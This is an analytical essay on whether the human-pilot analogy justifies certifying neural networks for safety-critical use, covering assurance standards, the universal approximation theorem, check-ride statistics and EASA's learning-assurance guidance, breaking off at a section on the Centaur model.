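# Whether human behaviour can be modelled as neural networks, and what that implies for comparing machine and human safety

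## The argument that people are learned systems too

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Networks now recognise images, write text and steer cars, and companies want to use them in safety-critical roles, where an error can kill or seriously injure someone. Engineers who approve equipment for such roles ordinarily expect a specification of what it should do and evidence that it meets that specification. A trained network has no specification of that kind, and the people who trained it often cannot explain why it gave a particular output. One reply is that the same is true of human pilots, drivers and doctors. They learn their skills and nobody can read their brains like a design document, yet we let them do safety-critical work. The strength of this argument depends on how closely human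 thinking resembles a neural network, which is an open question in cognitive science, and on which kind of resemblance matters for safety.

In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Les Chambers (2025) complained that nobody had prescribed measures for evaluating the safety integrity of a large language model (a network that learns from text to produce text), and that its behaviour was a mystery even to its creators. He asked whether readers wanted such a component steering their car on a two-lane road, closing on oncoming traffic at 200 km/h, when its developer neither understood how it worked nor had documented how it should work. Derek Jones (2025) replied within two hours, writing "The same can be said about humans" beneath each of the three complaints.

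A distributed-systems researcher had considered and rejected this comparison in a 2019 blog post, written after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The researcher conceded that neural networks are too complex to predict except by running them and watching, and that one can suppose the same of human pilots and drivers. But the researcher argued that the analogy is false because a network is very different from an intelligent human mind, and because the comparison conflates two distinct models of control. The post's evidence that networks differ from minds is a handful of odd failures, such as an image network that makes mistakes when there is a toy elephant in the room. Jones gave no argument beyond the repeated sentence. Both left gaps in their arguments that one has to fill in to see whether they disagree.

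### Networks and training

A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds the products and its own constant, called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. A common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

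Suppose a single unit has to reproduce one driver's decisions to brake. It receives 0.8 for how close the car ahead is and 0.5 for how fast the gap is closing. Its weights are 1 and 2, and its bias is −1. The sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The sigmoid turns this into 0.69, which we can read as a 69% chance of braking. The driver did brake in the recorded example, so the right answer was 1. Training shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the error and to the input on that connection. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move to about 1.12 and 2.08 and the bias to about −0.85. The same input then gives 0.75. A real training run repeats this over a huge number of examples and, in a large language model, over billions of weights. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how much each weight deep inside the network contributed to the error.

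Nobody writes a rule about braking in this procedure. Engineers call the resulting network opaque, meaning that anyone with access can print out every weight but learn very little from them. Chambers calls it a "blob of data". It replaces a hierarchy of modules and subsystems that engineers used to test piece by piece.

### Assurance for ordinary software

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system before anyone uses it. The ELISA Project's *Safety-Critical Linux BOF* (2026), slides on using the Linux operating system in safety-critical products, reduces the demands of the various standards to requirements, testing, documentation and traceability. For an automatic brake, a requirement might be that the brake engages within a stated time of losing a signal. Traceability means that an inspector can trace that requirement to the lines of code that implement it and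 the test that checks them.

Different industries have their own safety standards. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Peter Ladkin (2025) lists DO-178C for avionics, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and IEC 61508 for process plants and much else. He counts more than 50 documentation requirements in the part of IEC 61508 that governs software. According to Chambers, that standard assumes a complete, correct and unambiguous specification that people can validate by running tests. He contrasts this with Tesla, where he says the specification is thousands of hours of video and the final validation amounts to putting a car on the road and counting how often the driver has to correct it.

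How engineers produce the evidence depends on the size of the program. *Applications with demanding safety requirements*, a 2016 post on the blog that later published the objection to the pilot analogy, describes two methods. For code that controls wing flaps or train brakes, engineers can prove mathematically that the program does what its specification requires. This works for programs of hundreds of lines, sometimes thousands. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel proved all of it correct, but they wrote the code and the proof together, and often shaped the code to suit the proof. Nobody can do that for air traffic control, so the buyer specifies each component, the vendor tests it against the specification, the buyer tests it again on delivery and once more after integration, and both repeat their tests for each patch.

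Neither route gives complete understanding. *Applications with demanding safety requirements* describes a Microsoft team that proved correct its implementation of Paxos, a method by which several computers agree on a value even when some of them fail. The team still had no idea whether the program would run, because the specification left out practical matters such as opening files. The program did run the first time. Large programs also contain bugs that appear only under rare timings and that developers work around without finding the cause. The post cites an IBM engineer who found that bug reports on a major product rose sharply after patches meant to fix earlier bugs.

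Chambers had quoted a 2022 paper by Rolf Johansson and Philip Koopman, who pointed out that little beyond expert opinion connects the prescribed engineering practices to safety on the road. Jones made use of this weakness too, answering that it sounded like how things already work for systems without language models. Chambers was sure he knew why the standards work. He thought they finally get clients to do what the textbooks recommend, because the clients won't be paid otherwise. Koopman defended the standards more modestly in a message that Chambers reproduced, writing that we can justify the old way in hindsight because it seems to work, even if we struggle to explain why.

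Koopman's defence of conventional assurance rests partly on decades of results from systems that engineers built in the conventional way. Software that follows the standards therefore has a reference class, a population of similar cases whose record we can use to judge what to expect of a new one. Human drivers have one too, which is why the defence matters for the comparison with people.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

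Written out, the argument runs:

1. Pilots, drivers and doctors acquire most of their skill by learning, and nobody has a specification of how any one of them reaches a decision.
2. Societies give these people safety-critical roles all the same, and are reasonable to do so.
3. **Weak conclusion:** being learned and opaque does not by itself rule a system out of a safety-critical role.
4. We trust a person in such a role because of training, examinations and a record of past work.
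5. A network can also have training, examinations and a record.
6. **Strong conclusion:** what makes us trust people should make us trust networks.

Taken literally, Jones's sentence states only the argument's first premise, and even that premise fits some of Chambers's complaints better than others. Human beings have no developer who understands how they work or has written a specification for them. But authorities do prescribe measures for evaluating people, such as examinations and medical checks for pilots and tests for drivers. Jones is right about measures only if he means the kind found in software standards.

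The weak conclusion rests on a counterexample to the claim that nothing learned and opaque belongs in a safety-critical role. Pilots are learned and opaque, and they hold such a role. One could answer that we tolerate people in these jobs because we have no alternative, and that engineers have surrounded them with safeguards that don't learn. The 2016 post gives the example of a train brake that stays off only while at least two out of three identical computers agree that the way is clear. This is a fair point about how we use people, but the driver of such a train is still learned and opaque, and can still do harm.

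Specialists on the standards already seem to be acting on something like the weak conclusion. Nobody Ladkin knows who is working on the third edition of IEC 61508 sees any way for a deep neural network to meet its software requirements. Many of them are nevertheless drafting another document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how critical systems may use "encapsulated" networks, which are enclosed within a larger engineered system. On this approach, opacity stops a network from qualifying as ordinary software, and engineers then look for another way to allow its use.

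The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, concludes that machine learning does not meet the standard for safety-critical systems. It gives two reasons. Complex models offer no guarantees on their performance, and even the most capable models cannot operate safely without human supervision where failures would cause harm. The first reason does not justify the conclusion alone, since human supervisors offer no guarantees either. The second could justify it, but that would require measuring how often the models fail compared with whatever would do the job in their place.

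The strong conclusion also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that an examination or a record carries the same information about a network as it does about a person. An example that Chambers uses for another purpose shows the problem. A car's software must distinguish a paper bag blowing across the road, which the car may drive through, from a mother and child crossing, for whom it may not drive on. No driving examiner checks this. The examiner watches the candidate for a short while on ordinary streets and infers decades of tolerable driving. That inference is reasonable because the candidate is human, and the examiner has known since childhood how people treat paper bags and children. A network that performed the same manoeuvres on the same streets would also pass, but the examiner would learn much less about it. Any proposal to test machines as airlines test their pilots, with a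 periodic check ride, has to make up for that difference.

The comparison should not idealise people, since we license drivers who will fail at a foreseeable emergency. The 2019 objection, written by someone who drives in the icy north of the United States, describes how people learn to handle a skid: the first few times, all their instincts are wrong, and freezing is the safest thing a beginner can do. The post then asks how anyone could train a network for such events, when every skid has its own trigger. One could ask the same about the beginner. But generations of beginners have skidded before, so we know roughly how it goes and how people learn from it.

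### Three kinds of likeness

People who say that humans are "like" neural networks may mean quite different things. A scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr helps to separate them. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that any information-processing system can be explained at three levels, and used a cash register as one example. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A register adds prices because the sum is what the customer owes. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that do this, such as gear wheels or transistors. Two registers can always show the same total and have nothing in common at the lower two levels.

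*Likeness of behaviour* means that a network gives the same outputs as a person for the same inputs, whatever happens inside. It belongs to the part of Marr's computational level that concerns what a system computes. *Likeness of computation* means that the network reaches its outputs by the same internal steps and representations as a person, which, despite the name, puts it at Marr's algorithmic level. *Likeness of origin* means only that both the person and the network learned their behaviour, and that nobody can read either like a design document. It falls outside Marr's levels because they describe how a system works, not how it came to work that way.

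The weak conclusion needs likeness of origin and nothing more. If brains turned out to work on principles wholly foreign to any network, pilots would still be learned, opaque and in the cockpit, and the counterexample would stand. (Whether people are opaque in a way that matters less, because they can give reasons for what they do, is a dispute of its own.)

Similar behaviour in tests is not enough to support the strong conclusion. A network that responded exactly as a good driver would to everything it could ever meet would drive just as safely, whatever its internal workings, but no test covers everything it could ever meet. Imagine a cash register that stores the right answer for every total under 100 and shows zero for anything larger. It would match an ordinary register through a morning of small purchases. An inspector who saw only those purchases and inferred that the register adds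 would be wrong, and seeing more purchases of the same size would not help.

Anyone arguing from tested cases to untested ones needs a reason to think that the network will continue to agree with people. Similar computation would provide one, because two systems that take the same steps on the same representations will also agree on untested inputs. A driving examiner relies on roughly this when assuming that a new driver sees the world much as other people do. Without that similarity, the remaining option is a long record of the network's own performance in the conditions where it will work. That argument does not depend on human cognition and uses only the human accident rate, as a benchmark the machine has to beat.

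Records of that kind take a long time to gather. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, quotes Ladkin on Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's 1993 result that statistical testing cannot establish in advance that software meets the upper three of IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels, which grade reliability. Ladkin adds that one can use statistics afterwards to check whether a system achieved its target, but that this usually takes years or decades of operation. To observe that something fails less often than once in a million hours, one has to watch it for more than a million hours.

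Jones and the 2019 blog post contradict each other less than it seemed. Jones's argument supports the claim that people and neural networks have similar origins, which the post more or less concedes. The post denies that they compute in similar ways, and so attacks the strong conclusion. But it also calls systems with neural networks at their core inherently uncertifiable, because nobody can carry out a rigorous adversarial analysis of their risks. A pilot is uncertifiable in that sense too. The conclusion that driving networks should stay off the road requires a further claim, that the checks we use on people fail when we apply them to networks. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how particular networks behave and compute, and calling the analogy false does not establish it.

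Cognitive scientists also disagree about how human cognition works. Connectionists hold that mental processes are activity in networks of simple, uniform units, and that learning and memory are stored in the strengths of the connections. On the symbolic view, thinking consists of formal operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer. Its defenders have objected since the 1980s that networks do not account for the way people recombine what they know. Dynamicists think that differential equations, which describe how a system changes continuously over time, capture cognition better than either of these views. The views are more compatible than their advocates have sometimes supposed, because a network can implement symbol manipulation. Connectionists might therefore be right at Marr's implementation level and symbolic theorists at his algorithmic level. Even if connectionism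 were correct, that would not prove that any given machine computes the way people do, because connectionist models need not be biologically realistic and two networks can do the same task by different internal steps.

### What the universal approximation theorem proves

There is a piece of mathematics that might seem to make all of this unnecessary. George Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, provided it has enough units. If human behaviour is such a function, then some network reproduces it to any accuracy we care to name. In symbols, for every continuous function f and every tolerance ε greater than zero there are a number N and a set of weights such that

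|f(x) − Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)| < ε for every x in the unit cube,

where j runs from 1 to N. Here x is a list of inputs, each between 0 and 1; σ is the sigmoid; wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of hidden unit j; and αⱼ is the weight that unit j has in the final sum. Cybenko showed this for any continuous sigmoidal σ, and in 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended the result to every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

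With one input, a very large weight makes the sigmoid so steep that it is practically a step. Many small steps, some going up and some down, add up to a staircase that can follow any continuous curve, and more steps allow a closer fit.

To apply the theorem to people, x would have to include much of a person's history, because their response depends on memory as well as on the present scene. The same person may also act differently on two identical occasions, in which case f should give the probability of an action. Some behaviour changes abruptly, as when a driver brakes at a certain distance but not slightly further away. A continuous sum cannot change abruptly, so it will be wrong in a band around the boundary, although more units can make the band as thin as one likes. None of these difficulties seems to rule out applying the theorem, and for the sake of argument we can grant that human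 behaviour, suitably encoded, meets its conditions.

Even so, this implies very little about safety. *The Universal Approximation Theorem*, a chapter of an online textbook, separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a good network exists, whether training can find it from finite data, and whether the trained network behaves well on new inputs. Cybenko's proof answers only the first question. It gives no procedure for finding the weights and no general limit on how many units a given function will need.

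The theorem guarantees that an accurate network exists but not that training will find it, and this matters in practice. In *Communications of the ACM*, Ted Lewis and Peter Denning had described networks as quite reliable on inputs from their training set and poor on new ones, and David Parnas had warned of unexpected failures on data radically different from the training set. A letter of August 2019, reproduced in *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning* (2019), went further and said that commercial systems, including some that perform safety-critical tasks, can fail in normal situations, on data extremely similar to their training data. The network in the theorem stays within ε of the target everywhere in the cube, so if a trained network fails close to its training examples, training found a different network.

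The theorem applies only inside the cube. The formula still gives a value outside it, but that value need not be close to f. Far enough out in any direction, each sigmoid approaches a constant, so the sum does too, regardless of what a person would do. Engineers call inputs unlike the training examples "out of distribution", and many of the emergencies they worry about are of this kind.

Much cruder devices, such as a lookup table, give the same guarantee. The table divides the range of each input into small intervals, which splits the cube into cells, and stores the person's response at the centre of each cell. Because f is continuous and the cube is bounded, sufficiently small cells keep the error below any ε. The table may be enormous (ten inputs with a hundred intervals each already make 10²⁰ entries), but the theorem doesn't limit the size of the network either. Polynomials also work,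 as Karl Weierstrass proved for functions of one variable in 1885. These results don't show that people are polynomials, or that a table of a good driver's responses could safely control a car on a road the table doesn't cover. The theorem shows that a network can in principle behave like a person over a bounded domain. Experiments are needed to determine whether an actual network does so, and whether the likeness extends to untested situations.

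## The pilot's check ride as a model for testing machines

When aviation authorities license pilots, they already approve learned, opaque decision-makers for safety-critical work. In 2020 Mark Roboff proposed approving neural networks in a similar way. At the time he chaired G-34/WG-114, a committee on artificial intelligence in aviation run jointly by the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The committee's more than 500 members were writing a standard that would give manufacturers a route to certification, a regulator's formal approval of aviation equipment.

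Roboff explained the idea in an Aviation Week opinion piece, *How To Demonstrate AI System’s Safety*. His committee had found no clear way to certify a neural network under existing aerospace standards, because nobody can read a trained network as an engineer reads code. He thought the check ride, a flight test in which an examiner watches a pilot at work, already provided a model for a new approach. We rely on flight schools, a curriculum and the check ride to decide whether to trust a pilot. Examiners don't measure the activity of the pilot's neurons, and wouldn't know how to interpret the measurements if they did.

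He compared deciding what counts as a proper ground school, the classroom part of pilot training, to deciding whether a network's training data represent the real world. He also compared deciding what counts as a thorough check ride to setting requirements for the simulators and procedures that test the network.

Both are good questions, and regulators have since worked extensively on the one about data. But Roboff assumed that check rides work and did not ask why. It is rather surprising that they do, because an examiner watches for a few hours and the pilot may then carry passengers for decades.

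### What a pilot's licence requires

The check ride is one part of a longer procedure. In the United States, Part 61 of the federal aviation regulations governs pilots' certificates and Part 121 governs the airlines. An airline captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate and a first-class medical certificate. For the medical certificate, a doctor examines the pilot's eyesight, hearing, heart, nervous system and mental health every year, or every six months once the pilot is 40.

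Candidates also need about 1,500 hours of flight time, including 100 at night and 75 on instruments, though former military pilots and graduates of some aviation courses need fewer. They take a course with at least 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in a simulator before the written test. The practical test combines oral questions with flying. In a steep turn, for instance, the candidate banks at 45 degrees and must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed. The examiner also stages emergencies, such as an engine failure during takeoff. To fly any jet, a pilot also needs a type rating, a separate approval for that model with its own test.

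Even then, the airline does not simply hand over the aircraft. New pilots on a jet first fly ordinary passenger routes under the supervision of a check pilot, normally for at least 25 hours. Captains take a proficiency check at least once a year, with another check or a simulator course in between, and once a year a check pilot observes them on a normal flight. (Some airlines use a different schedule that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration or FAA, has approved.)

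Roboff's analogies cover the teaching and the practical test but leave out the medical exam, the logged hours, the supervised flying and the repeated checks. Some of these are hard to apply to machines. In the medical exam, for example, a doctor checks for a list of conditions that make people dangerous at the controls, which is based on medicine's long record of how human bodies and minds fail. Engineers know some of the ways networks fail, but nobody has a comparably settled list for machines.

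### The rule of three

How much does a clean test tell us if we know nothing else about the candidate? Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time, so we set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

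p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A check ride with sixty separate manoeuvres would be thorough. If the candidate gets all sixty right, the rule of three puts the upper bound on their failure rate at 3/60, or 5%. No airline would employ a pilot who failed one manoeuvre in twenty, but the test alone can't rule out a failure rate that high.

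An accident-free logbook is limited evidence that a pilot is safe. If a pilot has flown 1,500 hours without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that their accident rate is below one in 500 hours. US airline pilots may fly up to 1,000 hours a year, so that bound would allow up to two accidents a year. Even after an accident-free career of 30,000 hours, the bound is one in 10,000 hours.

Showing that something fails on fewer than one flight in a million takes about three million flights without a failure. At an hour and a half per flight, that is more than 500 years in the air. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Any failure makes these tests longer. For example, the three million flights become about 4.7 million with one failure and about 6.3 million with two.

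The rule assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, but a check ride deliberately doesn't, which makes it more informative than the 5% suggests. Suppose an engine fails on one takeoff in 100,000, and a candidate handles sixty staged engine failures correctly. By the rule, the candidate mishandles at most 5% of engine failures, so at most one takeoff in two million ends badly for this reason. Establishing the same bound from ordinary takeoffs would take about six million of them. But the calculation gives no bound on failures that the examiner didn't think to stage.

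A network can also take far more tests than a person, which is a real advantage of Roboff's proposal. A thousand copies, each running in a simulator at ten times normal speed, would complete three million flights of an hour and a half in under three weeks. However, the result would only bound how often the network fails in the simulator. Whether that bound also holds in the air depends on how well the simulator reproduces the conditions of real flight, including those its designers didn't know they should reproduce.

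### Why a short test is enough for people

An examiner knows something about candidates before the test. Suppose past records show that nine in ten candidates are competent and fail one manoeuvre in a thousand, while the others fail one in ten. A competent candidate then gets through all sixty manoeuvres 94% of the time, and an incompetent one about 0.2% of the time. A clean ride therefore lowers the chance that a candidate is incompetent from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

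The numbers are invented, but they show how the test lets the examiner tell which of two familiar groups the candidate belongs to. Sixty manoeuvres are far too few to measure the candidate's own failure rate. But the examiner can expect a candidate who passes to do roughly as well as earlier licensed pilots, whose records include everything that went wrong, even the rare pilot who crashed on purpose. Commercial jets have a very good safety record. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so someone who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

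Licensed pilots are the reference class for a new candidate, but a new network has none. A network that fails one manoeuvre in every hundred would still complete sixty without a failure 55% of the time. A person with the same failure rate could also pass by luck, but instructors and many hundreds of hours of flying would usually have exposed the problem first.

Like the driving examiner, the flight examiner can assume that a person has some abilities the test doesn't cover, such as recognising a runway after its markings are repainted. A new network may lack these abilities and perform well only on the sixty manoeuvres in the test.

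Engineers could look for a network's reference class among other networks. The most similar network is usually an earlier version of the same one, but retraining can change any of the weights, and it is hard to predict which behaviour will change as a result. Engineers could also create a reference class by training many networks with the same method and testing them all. This would show whether the method gives consistent results. It would show less about how the networks behave in unfamiliar situations, because they would all have learned from the same data and might share any gaps in those data.

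Copies of a single network are more promising because they are identical, so their flight hours can be added together in a way that different pilots' hours can't. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would accumulate three million hours in one year, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million hours if none of the copies failed. The network could run in the background on these flights, with its decisions only recorded while a pilot stayed in control. When the pilot acted differently, though, the trial couldn't show what the network's decision would have led to. The copies would also share the same flaws, so a trigger that makes one fail can make them all fail on the same day, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

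Human pilots had no record at first either. The National Academies point out that the Wright brothers accepted a higher risk than people accept from aviation today, and that the level of risk a society tolerates often changes as a technology develops. Early aviators and their passengers took the risks that produced the record examiners now rely on. We could in principle let networks build up a record the same way, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has ruled this out. It wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" (EASA, 2026).

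### Testing a critical component

Some engineers think that even well-designed tests could never be enough for the most critical equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the rule that a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. The aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, each lasting about 90 minutes. Aircraft engineers therefore use a limit of one failure per billion hours.

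If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for another n at about 50–50. One can derive this by treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving a further m hours then comes to n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. On this reasoning, a billion hours of safe operation requires a billion hours of testing first, or around 115,000 years. With a thousand copies on test it would still take more than a century. (The rule of three gives three times as many hours because it asks for 95% confidence in the rate instead of even odds.)

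Yet airliners do obtain certificates, and their safety record suggests that this is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is because testing is only the last step. By then engineers have written requirements, checked the design against them and the program against the design, and set out the whole argument in an assurance case, a structured document of claims and the evidence for each. If all this makes us 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, then after n hours of testing without a failure we can expect about 10n more hours without one.

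The earlier work raises the chance of surviving another 10n hours from the 9% given by the formula above to at least 96%, even if we assume the least favourable failure rate for the case where a fault does exist. Bloomfield and Rushby then further reduce the testing needed at the beginning. Only a few aircraft carry a new system in its first year, so confidence in 100,000 hours of operation may be enough. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could finish in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports confidence in the second, when more aircraft carry the system, and so on.

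The engineering work behind flight software, like the reference class for a pilot, is prior evidence that lets a short test count for much more than it would alone. A network trained on examples has neither kind of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it qualifies for the tenfold extension, because its developers found its weights by experiment and can't explain why its behaviour is safe.

Nobody requires pilots to fail less often than once in a billion hours. That figure applies to equipment whose failure would by itself bring down the aircraft, whereas a pilot has a colleague in the next seat and warning systems that catch many mistakes. I think a network that takes over a pilot's job should only have to match a pilot, but a check ride couldn't show that it does. Establishing even a rate of one failure in a million flights would take three million flights, and the network would also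 need something like the colleague and the warning systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby's recommendation is close to that. They would surround the network with simpler guard systems that engineers can assure in the conventional way and that step in when the network goes wrong. Suppose the network does something dangerous at most once in 10,000 hours, and the guards miss at most one such event in 100,000. If the network and the guards fail independently, a disaster occurs no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, the network then needs only 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous event, which ten copies running continuously would complete in about four months.

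Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, go further and suggest that engineers often don't need to assure the network at all. In one of their designs, a monitor watches the state of the whole system and returns control to the old, conventional controller before anything dangerous can happen. The network can even keep learning, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what it does. Engineers instead have to show that the monitor detects trouble early enough, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the network nor the monitor can interfere with that controller.

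It is hard to build a guard that is both simple and well informed. Winther and Fredriksen think a car can avoid collisions with radar or laser sensors and a few fixed rules, while a network handles comfort. Bloomfield and Rushby are less optimistic, because a guard on a public road has to perceive other traffic, and that usually takes another network. Simple rules can stop a car for any large object ahead, but they are much worse at deciding which objects it should stop for, and a car that brakes hard for everything creates new dangers. A guard works best where one safe response is always available, so it suits a nuclear plant, which can shut down, better than an aircraft, which can't just stop in the air.

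The National Academies describe a related limit on conventional methods. In many industries, engineers present a safety case to show that they have identified the hazards and reduced the remaining risk to a tolerable level. They must define the environment in which the system will operate, and the safety case holds only if the actual environment is similar. The National Academies also list avionics, medical imaging and self-driving vehicles among the fields where engineers already apply deep networks. For many such uses, the environment is hard to describe completely.

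### Learning assurance

EASA has tried to supply the missing prior evidence by looking at how developers train the network. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency's first guidance, which introduced the term "learning assurance". In it, EASA asked whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and whether the developers have verified the learning process. It said the main challenge is to guarantee that a network trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on data it has never seen. EASA aimed to open the black box "as much as practicable", whereas Roboff was content to leave it shut.

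The developer first defines the conditions in which the network will operate. For a network that spots other aircraft through a camera, these might include altitude, light, haze and the kinds of aircraft nearby. The developer then shows that the data cover those conditions and keeps the training data separate from the final test data. Next, the developer tests the network on disturbed or unusual inputs. Monitoring continues after the network enters service.

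Luuk van Dijk founded Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such a detector, and worked with EASA on an early report about assurance for networks. At an online town hall in 2020, reported by Aviation Today, he called the common worry that networks are unpredictable "a bit of a red herring", because the finished system is perfectly reproducible. In his view, the developer has to show that the laboratory data represent the randomness of the real world well enough. Van Dijk had a product to sell, but his point about reproducibility is sound. Unlike a pilot, a trained network with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same input every time.

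His second point is harder to satisfy. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into requirements for a network and its data. A developer can show that the data cover every condition on a list, but this doesn't show that the list contains every condition that matters. When the candidate is a person, the examiner can rely on the reference class to cover conditions missing from the list.

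### Rules and certificates so far

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal is partly a response to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 0 covers automated analysis with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

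According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no person present.

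In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and that networks may not keep learning in service. Developers can retrain them offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035, and no systems that people cannot override until 2050. Approvals may come sooner, given how fast AI has developed, though aviation's forecasts for certifying networks have so far been too early.

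One example is the standard from Roboff's committee, which he expected by the autumn of 2022. The committee published its analysis of the gaps in existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), in April 2021. The standard itself, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft in August 2025, when EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on it. Slides presented that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE web page gives the end of 2026. Either date is about four years later than Roboff expected.

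Certification has been slow too. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean's traffic detector might be certified by early 2025. In June 2025, AIN reported that the company was still working with EASA and the FAA on two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. In October, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, then thought that a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the agency's recent work on AI but mentions no certificate for a neural network.

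Daedalean is seeking approval at level C on aviation's software scale, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Guidance for airliners allows a failure of the corresponding severity about once in 100,000 hours. The figures differ for the smaller aircraft the detector is meant for, but this gives a sense of scale. By the rule of three, testing to that rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred copies could complete in about four months. Tests can therefore provide a good part of the evidence at this level, but not at one failure in a billion hours, so EASA's decision to begin with less critical functions makes statistical as well as political sense.

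### How closely this resembles pilot licensing

EASA's approach has a counterpart for most parts of a pilot's licence, though some of them are loose.

| Pilot licensing | Nearest counterpart in EASA's approach |
|---|---|
| Ground school and flight training | Evidence that the training data cover the operating conditions |
| Practical test | Performance on separate test data, and robustness tests |
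| Type rating | Approval for one function in defined conditions |
| Supervised line flying | Human oversight at Level 2, with no fixed end |
| Recurrent checks | Continuous monitoring in service |
| Medical | Nothing close, though developers must control every change to the system |
| 1,500 logged hours | Nothing equivalent among the evidence EASA lists |

Roboff's two analogies hold up fairly well, since training data and test procedures are both central to EASA's approach. But EASA examines the data much more closely than any authority examines a pilot's education. Pilot candidates don't have to document every landing they have seen or prove that those landings were representative. Authorities can leave this unexamined in people because so many others have learned the same way and flown safely afterwards.

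The ban on learning in service is also the opposite of how we treat pilots. Airlines value experienced captains because they have kept learning since their last test. We accept this continued learning because experience generally makes pilots better, and we know roughly how. But when a network's weights change after a test, the test results describe the earlier version of the network.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical systems and that AI should meet the same standards as other aircraft equipment. It also wants people to remain the only decision-makers. Pilots' reasoning is no easier to inspect than a network's, so opacity can't be the whole objection. The association's better argument is that a pilot can anticipate a situation, whereas an AI system at the limit of its operating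 conditions may stop answering or give a made-up answer without warning.

The networks now closest to approval are meant for single tasks rather than a pilot's whole job. Van Dijk planned to take well-defined parts of flying, such as seeing other aircraft or recognising a runway, and build a system for each. The narrower the task, the easier it is to specify which conditions the data must cover and to collect enough failure-free hours. If a traffic detector misses an aircraft, the pilot may still see it. No authority licenses a person who can only spot traffic, so engineers have no check ride to copy for this task.

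## Centaur: a language model trained to predict human choices

Examiners can rely on a short test of a new pilot because the pilot resembles thousands of earlier ones. If a network responded to situations as people do, perhaps some of the human record would apply to it too. One of the broadest attempts at this is Centaur, a language model that a team led by Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) report in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* that Centaur predicts people's choices better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment.

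### Psych-101 and fine-tuning

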